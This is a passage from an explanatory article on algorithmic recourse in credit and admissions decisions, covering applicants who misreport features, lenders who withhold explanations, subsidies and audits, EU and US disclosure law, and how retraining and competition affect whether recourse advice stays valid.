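The contribution is normally positive when a person really changes, because there is good reason to accept the new profile, and normally negative when a person lies, because they still have the profile that the system rejected. In the 2020 leakage test, by contrast, people who saw someone else's explanation could only follow it honestly.

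An invented example shows why a bank might withhold a recommendation. The bank rejects two equally large groups, s1 and s2, and could recommend a profile with an outcome probability of 0.7.

| | Current outcome probability | Cost of a real change | Cost of misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| s2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Suppose anything the bank tells one applicant soon becomes public. If it recommends the profile to s1, each person in that group makes the change, and the bank gains 0.4. Each person in s2 copies the profile without changing anything, and the bank loses 0.6. Recommending the profile to both groups has the same result, because people in s2 still do better by lying. The bank therefore recommends nothing, and each person in s1 loses a surplus of 0.7 because people in s2 would have used the advice to lie.

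Withholding only some explanations may not help a bank much. Suppose each explanation it gives out becomes public with probability 0.7, the value Chen and colleagues use in their experiments. If the bank gives out three explanations that a particular person could copy, the chance that at least one becomes public is 97%. Withholding one lowers this only to 91%, and withholding two lowers it to 70%. This helps explain why Chen and colleagues find that decision makers often have an incentive to withhold recourse from most people, if not everyone.

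The expected number of people who would find it easier to lie than to make a real change is a submodular function of the set of explanations, but the bank wants to minimize this number. The greedy algorithm's 63% guarantee is for maximizing such functions, so it no longer applies. Chen and colleagues proved that choosing the best set is again NP-hard, and used local search in their experiments.

### The experiments and who bears the cost

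Chen and colleagues ran simulations on data about law students taking the bar exam, adults' incomes and German borrowers. They repeated each experiment 100 times with different samples of people and random weights in the two cost functions. As the system offered recourse to more people, people shifted from making real changes to lying, and this shift was similar with other probabilities of disclosure and with two types of classifier.

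The direction of this result is plausible, but its size depends on how hard it is to lie, and the random weights are not evidence of how hard that is on actual loan applications. The only recourse the system can recommend in this model is the easiest real change, which usually leads to a profile that is close to the decision boundary and easy to copy. A bank could instead recommend a profile further inside the accepted region, or raise its cutoff to allow for lies, as the school in the books example did. Either change might let the bank help some people it would otherwise have told nothing.

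Chen and colleagues conclude that withholding recourse tends to hurt disadvantaged groups more. They compared white with non-white students, men with women in the income data, and younger with older borrowers. For each group, they measured how often people made real changes and how much extra effort they needed when the system withheld their easiest option and left them to aim for a public profile. The conclusion fits the idea that people for whom change is harder are less able to reach a more distant target.

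Their measure of extra effort sums costs across a group without dividing by the number of people. In the simple case for which they prove their results, the gap between two groups comes entirely from the number of people rejected in each. A group with twice as many rejected applicants appears twice as badly off, even if each person needs the same extra effort. The gap in the share of people who make real changes is better evidence of a difference between individuals.

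### Subsidies, audits and penalties

A subsidy lowers the cost of a real change without making it easier to lie. In Chen and colleagues' model, a subsidy of α reduces each person's cost from c_R to (1 − α)c_R. For example, a government or another outside body might fund free classes on managing money.

In the example with two groups, a subsidy of 60% lowers the cost of a real change for s2 from 0.9 to 0.36. This is less than the 0.4 cost of lying, so both groups would now make the change if the bank recommended it. The bank would gain 0.4 from each person and would have no reason to stay silent. A subsidy of 50% would achieve nothing, because lying would still cost s2 less than a real change and the bank would still withhold its advice.

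Chen and colleagues proved that subsidies lead more people to make real changes and reduce the extra effort caused by withholding. Under further assumptions about costs, subsidies also raise the system's utility. Because these proofs treat the set of public profiles as fixed, they show how applicants respond to a subsidy, but not that the system will then offer recourse to more of them, as the bank does in the example.

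Small subsidies can also widen the gap between groups. In the experiments, people who already found change easy were the first to benefit, and they were mostly in the advantaged group. The gap narrowed only with larger subsidies, and it disappears when recourse is free. It isn't clear how large a subsidy has to be to narrow the gap, because the paper labels subsidy levels inconsistently. In its theory, a level of 1 makes recourse free, but its discussion of one experiment describes levels of 0.4 and below as strong.

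A bank could instead make lying more costly. Suppose it audits a quarter of applicants, every audit detects any lie, and each liar caught pays a fine equivalent to a loss of 2.4. Misreporting then costs s2 an average of 0.4 + 0.25 × 2.4 = 1, so these applicants would rather make the real change, which costs 0.9. This requires no subsidy, but s2 keeps a surplus of only 0.1, compared with 0.64 under the 60% subsidy.

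Chen and colleagues prefer subsidies mainly because audits make mistakes. If one in twenty honest people audited here were wrongly found to have lied, the average cost of applying honestly would rise by only 0.03, but each of those people would pay a fine worth more than twice the loan after doing what the bank had asked. Subsidies avoid this because the bank doesn't have to verify anything. However, subsidies cost money, and who should pay, and how much, remains an open question. In the example, a quarter of the money goes to s1, whose members would have made the change without it.

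For many loans, a lender can check debts and missed payments against a credit report, as Goldman Sachs does. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bank might limit recourse to people whose features are hard to misreport. This would deal with misreported debts, but might leave out people whose easiest improvement, such as a rise in informal earnings, is hard to prove.

### The case for offering recourse to everyone

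Both models predict that lenders will offer recourse only when it pays. Olckers and Walsh contrast this with *The Philosophical Basis of Algorithmic Recourse* (2020), in which Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that recourse supports people's trust and their ability to make long-term plans. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, and the car to get to work, so one rejection can disrupt all the plans that depend on the loan. On this view, recourse matters even to people who never use it, because it lets them expect to be able to put things right if something goes wrong. This implies that everyone should have it.

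The screening model leaves out the benefit described in this argument, because it includes only the decision and the cost of the requirement in an applicant's payoff. The argument is also an objection to some of the recourse that lenders would choose to offer. In the example, an applicant at 0.65 could plan on getting the loan when the bank only accepted or rejected people, but can't once the chance of getting it falls to 26%.

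Requiring lenders to offer recourse to everyone would cost them little in some cases. In the example, a bank forced to make an offer to an applicant at 0.30 would lose an average of 0.03 if it set the highest requirement it could. The loss rises to 0.18 for an applicant who is certain to be unprofitable. But if the bank could set any requirement, it could ask for 4.2, which no unprofitable applicants and only 8% of profitable ones would complete. The bank would then comply with the rule while giving most applicants no reason to expect that they could change the decision.

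A useful mandate would therefore have to limit how demanding the requirements can be. Olckers and Walsh suggest that a regulator could set this limit, or a minimum level of access, but warn that lenders might respond by becoming stricter at the first stage. A rule that helped people below the old cutoff could then cause more people above it to lose outright acceptance. Competition might prevent this, since those people could apply elsewhere, but the model has only one lender.

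### What the law requires

European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation, but not to recourse. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated her credit as too poor. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that someone in her position has a right to an explanation of how the system worked and why it produced its result. This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects.

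The right exists mainly so that people can give their own view of a decision and contest it. The company must explain, in an intelligible way, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. The court suggested that counterfactual information could be enough, but it didn't say that the change has to be feasible or that the company must accept someone who makes it. The data in this case included the woman's date of birth, address and sex, so a true counterfactual might have named something she couldn't change.

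Austrian law had generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret, but the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union bars countries from imposing such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy has to show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests in each case. A European lender therefore can't refuse all explanations simply because they might reveal its rule, though it may be able to choose a form that is harder to copy than an accepted profile.

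American lenders have to give reasons for a rejection, but these can be much less specific than a counterfactual explanation. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires an adverse-action notice that states the principal reasons for the decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, states that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender used. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or name a target for the applicant to reach. It can write "length of residence", for example, instead of "too short a period of residence".

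A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose any credit score they used and usually up to four factors that lowered it. Upadhyay and colleagues' experiments with reason codes showed that such lists can still be useful. However, participants in those experiments could see the available courses and knew that more stars were better, whereas a loan applicant may not know how much to change. This vagueness helps a lender worried about imitation, because a list of factors doesn't give anyone an accepted profile to copy.

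In guidance printed in the Federal Register (2024), American regulators described these notices as both a safeguard against discrimination and an educational tool that helps people improve their credit status or correct lenders' mistakes. That help is one of the aims of recourse, but the educational purpose doesn't oblige a lender to say which improvement would be enough.

The duty to give reasons also applies when a lender uses a complicated model. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB applied it to lenders whose algorithms prevent them from identifying specific reasons. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the requirement remained in Regulation B. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the bureau issued a new circular in May 2026, again telling lenders that an uninterpretable model does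 not excuse them from giving specific reasons.

Other changes to Regulation B in 2026 could affect who gets recourse. Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026) lists changes to small-business lending deadlines, special purpose credit programs and liability for disparate impact, which means harming one group more than another, whether or not this is intended. Without a rule against disparate impact, it might be hard to challenge a lender that withheld recourse only to prevent lying but left out more women than men as a result. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that two organisations challenged the CFPB's rollback in a federal court in October 2026.

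## What happens when many people follow the advice

When many people act on a lender's advice, as in Path to Apple Card, they can change the data the lender uses to train its model, and they may compete with one another. The basic game leaves out both effects by assuming that people who change their profile repay as often as those who already had the new profile, and that one applicant's change doesn't affect anyone else's chances. Either assumption can fail even if every applicant is honest.

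### Advice that changes the prediction but not the outcome

The applicant who owed $3,250 could also have won approval by opening a savings account and a retirement account. A causal diagram, in which each arrow points from a cause to its effect, shows how this differs from paying off debt:

$$\text{debt} \longrightarrow \text{ability to repay} \longrightarrow \text{savings account}$$

Paying off debt makes an applicant better able to repay a new loan. People who can repay are also more likely to have money to save, so a savings account is a sign of a good borrower. But opening an account doesn't improve the ability to repay, so someone who opens one because the bank suggested it is no more likely to repay than before.

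Suppose 1,000 people with the same debt apply for a loan, and 700 would repay it. Of the 500 who have a savings account, 400 would repay, compared with 300 of the 500 who don't. A bank with a break-even level γ of 0.75 accepts everyone with an account and tells the others that opening one would have got them the loan.

| Stage | Repayment rate among account holders | Who gets the loan | Bank's gain per applicant |
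|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | 80% | The 500 account holders | 0.025 |
| Everyone has an account | 70% | Everyone | −0.05 |
| The bank retrains its model | 70% | Nobody | 0 |

Here, retraining the model on newer data leads the bank to reject all 1,000 applicants, including 400 reliable borrowers it used to accept. If the bank retrains before the new account holders reapply, it rejects them despite their new accounts. If it retrains afterwards, it has already made the bad loans. This harm can occur even if only some of the rejected applicants follow the advice, because the repayment rate among account holders falls below 75% once more than a third of the rejected applicants open an account.

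Researchers in causal inference distinguish P(y=1|x), the chance of a good outcome among people who have features x, from P(y=1|do(x)), the chance if someone changed people's features to x. People with an account repay at a rate of 0.8, but giving an account to each rejected applicant would leave their rate at 0.6, and the basic game uses 0.8 for both probabilities.

These people actually do what the bank asked, unlike applicants who copy a leaked profile. Their change is still manipulation in the causal sense, because it alters the model's inputs without altering the outcome.

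### What recourse does to accuracy

In *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) asked whether recourse leads a decision maker to make more mistakes. They measured a classifier's risk, which in the simplest case is the share of people it classifies wrongly. In their setting, rejected people may receive minimum-cost recourse, and some of them follow it.

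The two extreme cases are called compliant and defiant. In the compliant case, a person who moves to a new profile takes on the outcome probability of the people already there. In the defiant case, the person keeps their old outcome probability, as with the savings account, though they may be acting in good faith. Intermediate cases are weighted averages of these two.

Their main theorem covers the most accurate possible classifier, which accepts anyone with an outcome probability of at least 0.5. It assumes that this probability is exactly 0.5 everywhere on the decision boundary, and that a longer move in the same direction always costs more, so that the easiest change takes people only as far as the boundary. If a share s of the population follows the advice, and these people had an average outcome probability of q beforehand, the risk rises by

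$$\text{compliant: } s\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - q\right) \qquad\qquad \text{defiant: } s\,(1 - 2q)$$

Both expressions are positive because the classifier rejects only people whose outcome probability is below 0.5. The rise in the defiant case is twice as large.

Suppose 100 rejected applicants each have a 20% chance of repaying. The next table adds the bank's payoff when γ = 0.5 and a last row for people who really improve and reach a safer target.

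| What the 100 applicants do | How many would repay | Wrong decisions | Bank's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay rejected | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Move to the boundary, compliant | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Move to the boundary, defiant | 20 | 80 | −30 |
| Move to a profile at 0.9, compliant | 90 | 10 | 40 |

The theorem holds however many people follow the advice. Fokkema and colleagues illustrated it with two equally large classes whose features follow bell curves. If the class averages are two standard deviations apart, the formulas give an error rate of about 16% without recourse. If every rejected person follows the advice, the rate rises to 33% in the compliant case and 50% in the defiant case. They also extended the theorem to nearly optimal classifiers, and found that the risk rose in a large majority of their experiments on simulated and real data.

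The paper concludes that recourse is not reliably beneficial and that the current approach needs rethinking. The evidence is strong for the defiant case, where the bank loses money on almost any target. For the compliant case, accuracy is a questionable measure of harm. In the table, 30 more people would repay after moving to the boundary, all 100 get a loan, and the bank breaks even. The error rate rises because rejecting someone who would default counts as correct, while lending to someone with an even chance of repaying counts as half an error. Those who default may still be worse off, but the error rate doesn't measure that harm.

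The compliant result also depends on people stopping at the boundary. Fokkema and colleagues note that a method would have to take the outcome probability into account to avoid this. The selection rule in the basic game does so by choosing the safest profile that the applicant will accept. Both sides can gain from such a target if people really improve, but otherwise a safer target only makes the applicant spend more effort before the bank makes the same bad loan.

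A decision maker that expects these responses can adjust its classifier in advance. In the defiant case, it can undo the effect of recourse and return to its original risk, as the school could by raising its cutoff from 100 books to 199. Everyone then bears the burden of recourse without anyone gaining from it. In the compliant case, adjusting the classifier reduces the risk, although people may have to do more to be accepted.

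### When retraining breaks the promise

Applicants care more about whether the advice will still work when they reapply than about accuracy. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) calls advice performatively valid if a retrained model still accepts every profile that the original model accepted for the people concerned. This must hold whatever share of the new data comes from people who followed the advice.

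In the main example, a company decides whom to interview for a software engineering job. A master's degree makes applicants more qualified, and qualified applicants tend to be active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Applicants could raise their activity with a tool that makes automatic daily contributions. If many do, GitHub activity stops being a sign of skill, and a retrained model will no longer use it.

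König and colleagues proved that advice stays valid if, among people with the same final profile, knowing who followed the advice doesn't help to predict the outcome. When no hidden factor causes several of the variables at once, only two things can break this condition:

- The advice tells people to change an effect of the outcome, such as GitHub activity.
- The decision or the advice depends on such an effect, even if the advice itself is to change a cause.

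The second problem is harder to spot. In one of the paper's examples, half of all applicants have a degree. Applicants also differ in how well they work independently, which the company can't observe. This ability is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Applicants with a degree are qualified if it is above 0.45, and those without one are qualified if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but people without one are active only if they are qualified.

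The company accepts anyone with a degree, since 55% of them are qualified and its cutoff is 50%. It rejects people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity and advises them to get a degree. The advice helps because a degree is a real cause of being qualified. None of these applicants was qualified before, and 18% (0.10/0.55) are qualified afterwards. But this is far below the 55% for people who already had degrees, because the rejected applicants are the ones who work least well independently.

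If newcomers make up a fifth of the people with a degree and GitHub activity, the qualified share falls to 0.2 × 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.476. The company's retrained model then rejects everyone in this group, including people who had a degree from the start.

König and colleagues identify two conditions under which advice to change only causes stays valid. In the first, the hidden influences take new random values before the next decision. Their example is a psychiatric patient applying for a day out, whose condition that day might depend on the weather. In the second, the hidden influences stay the same, but the new profile is as informative about them as the old one. This holds, for instance, when the influences simply add to or multiply the effects of the observed features. It fails in the degree example because GitHub activity is informative only about applicants without a degree. If neither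 condition holds, the advice is guaranteed to stay valid if both the decisions and the advice leave out features that are effects rather than causes, but this may make the model much less accurate.

The experiments compared minimum-cost counterfactual explanations with two other kinds of recourse. Causal recourse finds the easiest action that will probably reverse the decision, taking into account how one feature affects another. Improvement-focused recourse finds the easiest action that will probably make the person qualified. The next table shows how many percentage points the acceptance rate fell for people who followed the advice, after the model was retrained on data in which they made up a third.

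| Setting | Counterfactual explanations | Causal recourse (individual version) | Improvement-focused recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, hidden influences add | 94 | 93 | 0 |
| Linear, hidden influences multiply | 85 | 85 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, hidden influences add | 88 | 87 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, hidden influences multiply | 1 | 16 | 0 |
| Cubic | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| College grades (real data) | 81 | 81 | 0 |

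Causal recourse does almost as badly as counterfactual explanations because both are designed to change the decision, and causal recourse uses the causal structure only to find an easier way to do so. The drops are large partly because König and colleagues made the effect easier to change than the cause, which led both methods to recommend changing the effect. The fourth setting shows that such advice can occasionally remain valid after retraining.

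Improvement-focused recourse remained valid even in settings that the theory doesn't cover. An applicant who follows it is therefore much less likely to waste effort. It may require more effort, though, which the experiments don't measure. The decision maker also gains if the people who improve end up above its break-even level, as in the basic game. But the method needs a correct causal model, which lenders rarely have.

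### Whether repeated retraining settles down

A bank that retrains every year will change its advice each time, and applicants will respond to the new advice. The bank with the savings account rule might never settle on a policy. Suppose it can observe every applicant's outcome and gets a new group of 1,000 applicants each year. After a year in which everyone opens an account, it stops rewarding accounts. The next group has no reason to open them, so having an account is again a sign of a good borrower, and the bank goes back to its old rule.

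If only a quarter of the rejected applicants followed the advice, the rule would remain stable, because account holders would still repay more than 75% of the time. But the bank would gain 0.006 per applicant, compared with 0.025 without recourse. A stable policy can therefore leave the bank worse off than giving no advice.

*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) works out when this process settles. The decision maker predicts a score, such as the chance of repayment, from a weighted sum of features. Each person receives the action that best balances a higher predicted score against the action's cost, which grows with the square of its size. The causal model then determines how the action affects other features and the true score. In the paper's simulated loan data, for example, one unit of education adds 0.5 to income, and each unit of income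 adds 1.5 to savings, so a unit of education raises savings by 0.75.

The decision maker retrains on people's new features and true scores, then repeats the process. A stable model is one that retraining reproduces. Avasarala and colleagues proved that repeated retraining approaches a stable model, given enough data, if

$$\kappa < \frac{\sigma}{\beta\Lambda}$$

Here κ measures how strongly people respond, so doubling it doubles every action. Λ is larger when changes are easy to make or spread widely through the causal model. The ratio σ/β is higher when the function that measures prediction error has a clear minimum and isn't too sensitive to changes in the data. Under this condition, each round of retraining moves the model less than the one before. The stable model is also close to the one with the lowest prediction error after people respond, and the possible distance between them grows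 with κ.

The condition is far stricter than necessary. In the experiments, it guaranteed convergence only for κ up to about 0.00000001. On data from 30,000 Taiwanese credit card clients, full retraining converged within a few rounds at every value of κ tested. On the simulated loans, it converged at low values but not at 5, 10 or 15. The advantage of a stable model over one that ignored people's responses grew as κ rose.

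These results are weaker evidence on manipulation. Avasarala and colleagues say that accounting for causes reduces the incentive to manipulate features, but their experiments measure prediction error and the size of people's changes, not how much of the change is manipulation. The Taiwanese clients' outcome scores came from a regression on the same features, so the data can't separate features that cause default from those that only predict it. The objective also leaves out the bank's profit and people's surplus, so a bank could predict perfectly that a change will be useless and still have applicants who make it.

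### Ten applicants for three places

Even advice that truly improves people can fail if the decision maker has a fixed number of places. Suppose a university admits the three of its ten applicants with the highest percentage chance of finishing the degree. A place adds 1 to an applicant's payoff, and each percentage point of real improvement subtracts 0.02.

| Applicant | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
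|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of finishing (%) | 90 | 80 | 70 | 65 | 60 | 55 | 50 | 45 | 40 | 35 |
| Cost of reaching 71% | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.72 |

The university admits A, B and C. It can truthfully tell each of the other seven applicants that they would have got in with 71%, and a place is worth more to each of them than the effort of reaching that score. If all seven follow the advice, A and B keep their places, but C loses theirs and the seven compete for it. If the university draws lots, each of the seven has a one-in-seven chance.

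The applicants' combined surplus falls from 3 to 0.06, because they spend 2.94 and the number of places stays the same. The university benefits only slightly, since the average chance that an admitted applicant finishes rises from 80% to 80.3%. Rejected applicants might still benefit elsewhere, for instance if they have learned something useful, but they get nothing from this university for improving.

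Applicants who foresaw the competition would be more careful. If D, E and F all aimed for 71%, each would have a one-in-three chance, just above F's cost of 0.32. G would stay out. But any of the three could then avoid the lottery by aiming for 72%, and the others would have to respond, so the percentage needed would keep rising.

The basic game avoids this because the decision maker accepts everyone who reaches a recommended profile. A lender with enough money for every profitable loan can keep a promise to do this. The university can promise places to at most three people, and it can keep a promise to D only by turning C away.

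### Setting targets for a moving cutoff

In Jabbari's model of this problem, the decision maker accepts a fixed share of people, those with the highest scores. The scoring model stays the same, but the cutoff moves as people improve. The decision maker chooses whom to advise and what score each of them should aim for, so as to minimise

$$\text{average cost} - \lambda \times \text{share of initially rejected people who get a place}$$

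The weight λ is the value of a place, measured in units of cost. In the main experiments, the decision maker accepted 40% of people, and each person had a budget of 0.75.

Recourse that takes the least effort to reach the original cutoff barely raises people's chances, because those accepted at first already fill all the places. Applicants have to aim above that cutoff.

Jabbari compared a common target with personalised targets based on each person's features. Personalised targets got the most people accepted, but a common target often had a lower cost at low or moderate acceptance rates. Across the datasets and scoring models, at a λ of 3, the average cost to recipients was 0.51 to 0.58 with a common target and 0.70 to 0.75, nearly the whole budget, with personalised targets. On Californian income data with a budget of 1.5 and a λ of 10, both approaches got about 51% of the initially rejected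 people accepted, at an average cost of 0.61 with a common target and 1.11 with personalised targets.

This 51% leaves out the people who had places at first. The rejected group makes up 60% of the population, so its successful members take places equal to about 31% of the population. Only 40% of the population can have places, so roughly three-quarters of the people accepted at first must lose theirs. Whenever one person gains a place, another loses one, so people as a whole are worse off by all the effort they spend. The decision maker benefits if higher scores mean better outcomes, as the model assumes. Jabbari acknowledges that initially accepted people may lose access, but the objective gives them no weight.

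Advising fewer people can reduce wasted effort. In one simulated population, a policy that chose whom to advise got 13.9% of rejected people accepted, with an average effort of 0.148. When Jabbari kept the same targets but advised everyone who could reach them, the share rose only to 14.4%, while the average effort rose to 0.223. Most of the extra effort came from people who were still rejected.

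Partial take-up had a similar effect on German credit data. When everyone followed the advice, 31.2% were accepted and the average effort was 0.493. When each person followed it with a probability of one half, 20.9% were accepted and the average effort was half as much. Each acceptance took about 1.2 units of effort instead of 1.6 because there was less competition.

Choosing whom to advise can also widen gaps between groups. On American census data, the personalised policy advised 84% of the rejected men who could reach the original cutoff and 67% of the rejected women who could. Recourse raised the acceptance rate by 23 percentage points for rejected men and 11 for rejected women.

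### When the bar keeps rising

Jabbari's model stops after one round, while *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) models repeated rounds of competition. In each round, an institution selects a fixed share of candidates by a weighted score, and rejected candidates improve in the direction that raises their score. The institution then chooses new weights for the next round.

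The weight on each feature is proportional to its average among the selected candidates. They therefore set both the standard and the direction in which everyone else has to improve. If a candidate makes the smallest change that reaches the current cutoff, the cost is

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{2\lVert w_A \rVert^2}$$

where Δ is the candidate's distance below the cutoff and w_A contains the weights on the features that people can change. A candidate twice as far below the cutoff faces four times the cost. If the weights in w_A are small, even a narrow gap is expensive to close.

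Yang and Zhu define a recourse equilibrium as a state in which no rejected candidate changes anything. According to them, this can happen either because the score depends only on features that nobody can change or because the remaining improvements are not worth the effort. In their model, improvement gets harder as a candidate nears a ceiling, such as the top mark in an exam. A candidate stops trying when the distance to the ceiling is at most θ/S, where θ measures this extra difficulty and S is the value to the candidate of one more mark. If θ is 1 and S is 0.2, candidates stop five marks short.

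In a simulation of graduate admissions, candidates could not change their grade average but could raise their score on the GRE, an entrance exam, up to a ceiling set at 340. GRE scores rose over the first 20 rounds, then levelled off as candidates approached the ceiling. If everyone ends up near the ceiling, the exam no longer distinguishes much between candidates, and grades matter more. Those with low grades may then have studied hard without improving their chances of admission.

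In this equilibrium, nobody wants to put in more effort, but the candidates have collectively spent effort competing for the same number of places. Yang and Zhu report no figures for either side's welfare. The institution selects candidates with higher exam scores, but the model has no outcome y, so it can't show whether they make better students.

### Spreading people out

Another response to crowding is to send people to different targets. *Collective Counterfactual Explanations via Optimal Transport* (Ehyaei, Shirali and Samadi, 2024) compares minimum-cost recourse to a navigation app that sends every driver down the same quick route until it becomes slow. Such recourse can send many people to the same part of the decision boundary, often to profiles that few people have.

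The method first picks a band of accepted profiles just inside the boundary, wide enough to contain a chosen share of the population. It then assigns rejected people to profiles in the band so that they are spread in the same proportions as the people already there. Among all such assignments, it chooses the one that requires the least total effort. Finding this assignment is an optimal transport problem.

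Suppose 60% of the people in the band have profile u, 40% have profile v, and 100 rejected applicants all find u easier to reach. Minimum-cost recourse would send all of them to u. The collective method sends 60 to u and the other 40, those who need the least extra effort to reach v, to v. Applicants as a group make more effort than under minimum-cost recourse, but u is less crowded.

The value of spreading people out depends on how much harm crowding does, which the method doesn't measure. If the number of places is fixed, the cutoff would still have to rise, because the plan moves every rejected person into the accepted region. Having fewer borrowers right at the boundary may benefit the decision maker, but the objective doesn't include the decision maker's profit.

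The 40 applicants sent to v would also prefer u if they knew about it. Ehyaei and colleagues describe a market that could remove their incentive to switch. Intermediaries buy loans from banks and sell them to applicants at prices that depend on the profile. In equilibrium, the intermediary's margin equals the cost of the assigned change, so the applicant can't do better by choosing another change. Without such prices, the plan works only if applicants don't compare the advice they receive.

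### Several applicants and several lenders

When applicants can go to more than one lender, better coordination can lead to loans that would otherwise not be made. Suppose two banks can each make one loan, and both have rejected applicants t1 and t2. A loan is worth 1, and the next table shows what each applicant would have to spend to qualify.

| | Bank 1 | Bank 2 |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
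| t2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Both applicants find Bank 1 easier, so advising them separately would send both there. They would spend 0.5 between them and get one loan, for a combined surplus of 0.5. If t1 went to Bank 2 and t2 to Bank 1 instead, each would spend 0.3 and get a loan, for a combined surplus of 1.4. Each bank would make one loan, and would gain from it if the borrower's outcome probability was above that bank's break-even level.

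*Your Recourse, My Loss?* (Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi, 2025) solves this assignment problem for any number of applicants and providers. Each provider has a limited number of places, and a central planner chooses the matches that maximize applicants' total welfare. An applicant's welfare from a match falls exponentially with the effort it requires. The paper compares the result with an ideal in which every applicant gets the provider that requires the least effort from them.

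In experiments with 200 applicants and 15 simulated providers, the best matching achieved 84% of the ideal on credit data and 83% on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict reoffending. The providers had 200 places in total, so the shortfall came from how the places were distributed. It disappeared when the planner could move places freely between providers, and the planner still achieved 95% on credit data and 93% on COMPAS when moving them carried a penalty.

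These percentages depend on how steeply welfare falls with cost, a rate that Khotanlou and colleagues chose. If cost did not affect welfare, the planner would reach 100% without moving any places. As cost matters more, the ratio falls and then recovers. They also tested giving more weight to applicants with low welfare. On the COMPAS data, this doubled the welfare of the worst-off matched applicant, from about 0.06 to 0.12, and reduced total welfare by only 3.4%.

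Coordination helps applicants as a group, but t1 has to spend 0.3 instead of the 0.2 needed at Bank 1, and may not agree to go elsewhere. The model also assumes that providers have no preference among qualified applicants. If t1 would be the safer borrower, Bank 1 has a reason to compete for t1 instead of following the plan, and t2 might then have to spend 0.9 to qualify at Bank 2.
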